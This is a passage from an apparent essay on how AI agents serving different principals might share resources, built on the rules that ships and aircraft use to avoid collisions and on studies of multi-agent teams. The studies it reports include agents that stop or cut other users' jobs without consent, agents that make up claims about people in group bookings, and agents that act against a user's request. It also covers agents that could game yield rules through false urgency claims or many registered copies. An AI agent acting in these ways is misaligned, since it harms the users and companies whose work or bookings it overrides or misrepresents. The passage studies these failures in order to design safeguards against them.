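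A copilot with no official duties on the flight twice pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The first time, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's operations manual supported both positions. It described correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important tools for avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The BFU found that the international rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory, and recommended that pilots be required to follow the advisory whatever the controller says.

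TCAS could reverse its advisories during an encounter, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended together and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse them. A later version of the software detects this pattern, in which one crew follows its advisory, the other doesn't, and both aircraft climb or descend together.

The failure came from outside the exchange between the computers. The Tupolev crew also had orders from a controller, who could not see the computers' advisories, and nothing the crew had learned made clear which to follow. AI agents will often face the same problem, because an agent may take instructions from its user, its company and a shared protocol at once. A yield rule for agents therefore has to state what happens when an agent's own user orders it not to yield, and every developer has to handle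 that case the same way.

### What happens when nobody assigns the roles

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured what happens when each person has their own agent and all the agents share one resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared overnight budget for running AI jobs, a queue of software changes waiting to go into a release, a fully booked clinic, and a group order or booking. In each, they compared a single agent serving everybody with a team of agents that could message one another.

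| Setting and measure | Model | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job budget, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue, share of best feasible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
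| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 57% |

The clinic figures come from scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When all the facts came in one call, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol shrank to 4 points. In the group bookings, the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The nearest evidence for a yield rule comes from the release queue. Four users each wanted a change merged before a deadline, but there was too little testing capacity for all four. Left to themselves, the teams merged in an order that matched the changes' value for only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that began by dropping the last change. The teams reached 97 per cent of the best value, more than the shared agent did. Without a lead, Opus 5 teams did about as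 well with the published order, and so did Sonnet 5 teams once they were also told to drop the last change.

A known order provided most of the benefit of a leader, which is encouraging for settings where nobody can appoint one. But the test with a leader and a dropped change used only five runs of each of three scenarios, and someone with authority over all four users had written the order. Ships' crews don't need such a person, because they can work out their order from bearings and lights.

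### Giving the duty to one agent or to all of them

In the Jebel Ali case, the UK Supreme Court preferred a specific duty to general good seamanship. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in teams with a common goal. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents. The main task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

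The instructions conflict by design. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, but catching that many costs at least $1,445. The researchers judged the teams against the balance a single agent struck between the two targets. The teams caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Claude Opus 4.6. For two less capable models the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a model's capability did not predict the size of the gap.

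Another copy of Claude read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. These are the average gains over an ordinary team, with the share that those three behaviours account for:

| Change | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught (points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24.1 | 84% |
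| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Published safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead could change any file, including those written by other agents. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious within its own part.

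The statistics are consistent with no agent taking responsibility, but do not prove it. The copy of Claude that judged the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although its instructions were not to reason backwards from it. On the news task, the three behaviours helped explain the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models belonging to one organisation, so the manager could appoint a lead, whereas agents from rival companies would have to accept one.

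### What a cautious agent should do

A ship's officer who is unsure whether their ship must give way has to act as if it must. A developer might give an agent a similar default, such as "If unsure who yields, yield." But a ship yields by making a visible turn, while a software agent often yields by doing nothing.

Inaction is already a common failure. In the job-budget setting, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the clinic, Sonnet 5's agents often offered an urgent patient a waiting-list place or self-care advice instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues improved the results by naming the action. They told the agents to book a same-day visit, to act on information that arrived through another caller, and to finish the booking before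 ending the call. Success rose from 65 to 92 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 71 to 95 per cent for Opus 5.

The comparison with ships fails when both agents apply the default, because two ships that both turn to starboard usually pass further apart, while two agents that both withdraw leave the work undone. The better default depends on whether it is worse for both agents to act or for neither to act. Two agents that want to delete the same file should both stop, for example, but if they notice an urgent patient, both should act, because a duplicate booking is easy to cancel.

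### Holding a declared course, and when to stop

The software counterpart of the stand-on duty is a reservation with an expiry time. An agent declares that it will edit a file or keep a booking, and until the reservation expires, it may not change its plan and others may not interfere.

The group bookings show why both halves are needed. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the key user's request. Even when agents stated the request clearly, the agent that finalised the order often had not read it. The request had been sent to that agent in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but was in front of it when it finalised the order in only 47 to 67 per cent.

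Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed cases succeeded, compared with 46 per cent in a plain rerun. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Allowing only a lead agent to finalise the order made almost no difference. The platform itself enforced the duty to read messages, whereas no authority can enforce a ship's duties at sea in this way.

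Rule 17 first allows and then requires the stand-on vessel to act if the other vessel fails to give way. Agents need a similar rule because their partners may stop responding. In the clinic runs where agents could not message each other, the test software retired any GPT-5.6 Terra agent that gave five empty replies in a row. Calls to retired agents went unanswered, and none of the urgent patients who called one back got an appointment by the deadline. A reservation system could let another agent send a warning after one interval without a response, and require it to take over or alert a person after a second interval.

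Unlike a watch officer, who can see that the other ship has not turned, an agent waiting for a reply can't tell whether its partner has crashed, is still working or has already acted elsewhere. The time allowed for a reply also has to suit the task. Ten seconds is long for a program that can answer on its own, but very short for one that needs a manager's approval.

### What signals agent protocols provide

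The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, standardises some of the signals agents need. Each agent publishes a card with its name, skills, address and login method. When one agent sends another a task, both track it through a short list of states, such as submitted, working, waiting for input, completed, failed and cancelled. Another common standard, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and data.

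These standards cover who an agent is, what it can do and how far its work has progressed. The 2025 version of A2A has no rule for which of two agents must yield when both seek the same thing. Within one task it hardly needs one, because the agent that makes the request is the client and the other does the work, much as the roles in Lewis's telephone example depend on who made the call. But two clients may send conflicting requests to the same booking service in separate tasks. Both tasks can then have the status "working" while each undoes the other's changes.

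A yield rule would need a few more signals, perhaps "holding until 14:15", "giving way", "in doubt" and "taking over". Experience in aviation shows that such signals can be misread. An earlier version of TCAS told pilots "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when they needed to climb or descend less steeply, and several pilots did the opposite. To prevent this mistake, the next version announces "Level off, level off", which is less efficient when a smaller change would be enough.

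### Who answers for a breach

After two ships collide, a court divides the blame between them, and their owners or insurers pay. A software agent has no money to lose, so liability can work only through the company that deployed it. Srinivasan's safety leads improved the result even though they faced no penalty, but they shared the team's goal. Companies with competing interests need a stronger reason to carry out a burdensome duty.

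Burgess places the practical responsibility on the agent that depends on another's promise. That agent should have planned for a failure, and if it didn't, its own policy is at fault. This is sound engineering advice, and Rule 17 contains the same idea, since a stand-on vessel must eventually act to avoid a collision if the other vessel doesn't give way. As a rule for assigning liability, however, it would let agents break promises without bearing any of the resulting losses. Burgess leaves moral blame to social norms and the law, so this view can coexist with holding the agent that broke the promise responsible.

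Assigning liability also requires a record that both sides trust. Lercher and colleagues devised a way to check whether a ship acted lawfully without knowing its private goals. A similar check on agents would require a log of the facts each agent had when it acted, kept by someone other than the agent's owner.

### Two companies and one booking

Suppose a manufacturer and a haulier share a booking for loading bay 4 on Tuesday at 09:00, and each company's agent can edit it. On Monday afternoon the haulier learns that its truck can't arrive before 10:00. At the same time, the manufacturer decides to close the bay for repairs from 10:00, so its agent plans to move the booking to 08:00.

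Both agents read the booking. The haulier's agent changes the time to 10:00. The manufacturer's agent, still working from the old copy, changes it to 08:00, overwriting the haulier's edit. On Tuesday the truck arrives at a closed bay.

Many databases prevent this by rejecting an edit based on an out-of-date copy. But the manufacturer's agent would then read the booking again, see 10:00 and enter 08:00. The haulier's agent would change it back, and they could continue all night without making an invalid edit. It doesn't help if both agents defer, either. The haulier's agent enters 08:00 and the manufacturer's enters 10:00, so they have swapped positions, like the programs that kept exchanging levers.

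An added rule could require the agent of the company that owns the resource to stand on and the other to give way. If neither company owns it, the agent with the lower registered number stands on. Both agents can read the owner's name in the booking, so they reach the same answer.

- The manufacturer's agent enters 08:00 once and must leave it there for 15 minutes.
- The haulier's agent may not edit the time. Within those 15 minutes, it must accept 08:00 or release the booking. It can't make 08:00, so it releases the booking and takes bay 2 at 10:30.
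- If the haulier's agent has not replied after 10 minutes, the manufacturer's agent may send a warning and look for another customer. After 15 minutes, it must cancel the booking and alert a person at each company.

The truck now has somewhere to go, but this may not be the cheapest outcome. If delaying the repairs would have cost the manufacturer £40 and the new booking costs the haulier £300, the rule has wasted £260, because it depends on who owns the bay and not on how much each side would lose.

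### When yielding can be exploited

A collision badly harms both ships, so both crews want the rule to work. Software agents from different companies often have different goals, and a clash between them may do little harm, so they may have less reason to follow a shared rule.

Suppose two agents meet and both want to go first. Going first is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and if both insist, each loses *c*. A rule gives each agent priority in half its meetings. Most agents obey, and they also give way in the end if the other refuses to, as a staged release would require. A share *e* of agents never yields. The average results are:

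obeying agent: (1 − *e*)/2

agent that never yields: (1 − *e*) − *ec*

Never yielding pays better as long as *e* is below 1/(1 + 2*c*).

| Cost of a clash (*c*) | Possible example | Refusing to yield pays until this share of agents does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | An edit that an agent has to retry | 83% |
| 2 | A lost booking | 20% |
| 1,000 | A collision between ships | 0.05% |

At sea, the collision itself penalizes a ship that fails to yield, but for software agents a penalty may have to come from outside. Suppose going first is worth 1, and an agent that breaks its duty to yield pays a fine *F* if the breach is detected, which happens with probability *q*. The agent gains nothing by refusing to yield once *qF* is at least 1. If only one breach in four were detected, the fine would have to be at least four times what going first is worth.

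Some evidence suggests that models differ in how readily they override others. In the job-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference, so the agents may have been cutting less valuable work. The experiment didn't test whether an agent would single out a partner that was required to yield. Also, a Claude model judged whether users had consented, and its judgements weren't checked against human ones.

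A rule is easier to exploit when it depends on information that others can't check. A fishing vessel's lights signal its priority, and other crews can often confirm it by seeing the nets. An agent that claims an urgent deadline may be the only one that knows whether the deadline exists. A rule that favours urgent work would therefore reward false claims, and agents already make unsupported ones. Another Claude judge found at least one invented claim about a person in 58 per cent of Opus 5's group-booking runs and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Ownership and the platform's record of when a request was made are harder to fake.

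Tie-breaks are also harder for software agents because a company can run a thousand copies of one agent, while an aircraft has only one address. If the copies share a name, a tie-break by name cannot separate them. If each copy gets its own number and low numbers win, the company can register many copies and send the one with the lowest number. A "first request wins" rule gives the company a reason to send a thousand requests. The registry would therefore have to identify each copy for tie-breaks, but count all the copies as one company for priority.

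Officers on two ships usually have several minutes to notice that they have misunderstood each other, but two software agents can overwrite a booking hundreds of times before a person looks. Requiring both agents to stop and call for help after a set number of edits would restore some of that time.

### Common standards or local negotiation

Whoever writes a yield rule needs some authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept the rules of a shared platform, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Within a single organisation, a manager can name a safety lead, and a shared platform can block unread commitments. On the open internet, a rule works only if developers have adopted it before their agents meet.

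The main argument for a common standard is that organisations can otherwise issue conflicting instructions for the same machine, as the manuals that contributed to the Überlingen collision did. In aviation, the United Nations agency ICAO can change the rules for everyone at once. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made its provisions for a newer collision-avoidance system applicable from 3 November 2022. AI agents have no equivalent body. Shared principles such as Hayler's coordination-friendly definitions might fill part of the gap, but they advise an agent how to reason and do not specify, for example, which agent is entitled to use a loading bay.

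The argument for local negotiation is that agents know things that can't be written into a general rule. In the loading-bay example, the haulier could pay the manufacturer £100 to delay the repairs, and both would be better off. Burgess adds that an agent can always ignore an order, so one agent influences another only when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it.

But negotiation can also fail. If the truck is then turned away at a cost of £2,000, negotiation beats the £300 rule only when it fails less than about 13 per cent of the time. If the rule applies whenever negotiation fails, a failure costs £300 and the time spent talking. The US inland rules for ships similarly set a default for how two vessels meeting head-on should pass "unless otherwise agreed".

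A minimal common rule that agents can add agreements to therefore seems better than the rule or agreements alone, provided that both agents know whether they have an agreement. The shared record could treat an agreement as binding only if both agents accept the same version before a deadline. If either acceptance is missing, the common rule applies, so the manufacturer's agent keeps to its plan and the haulier's agent gives way.
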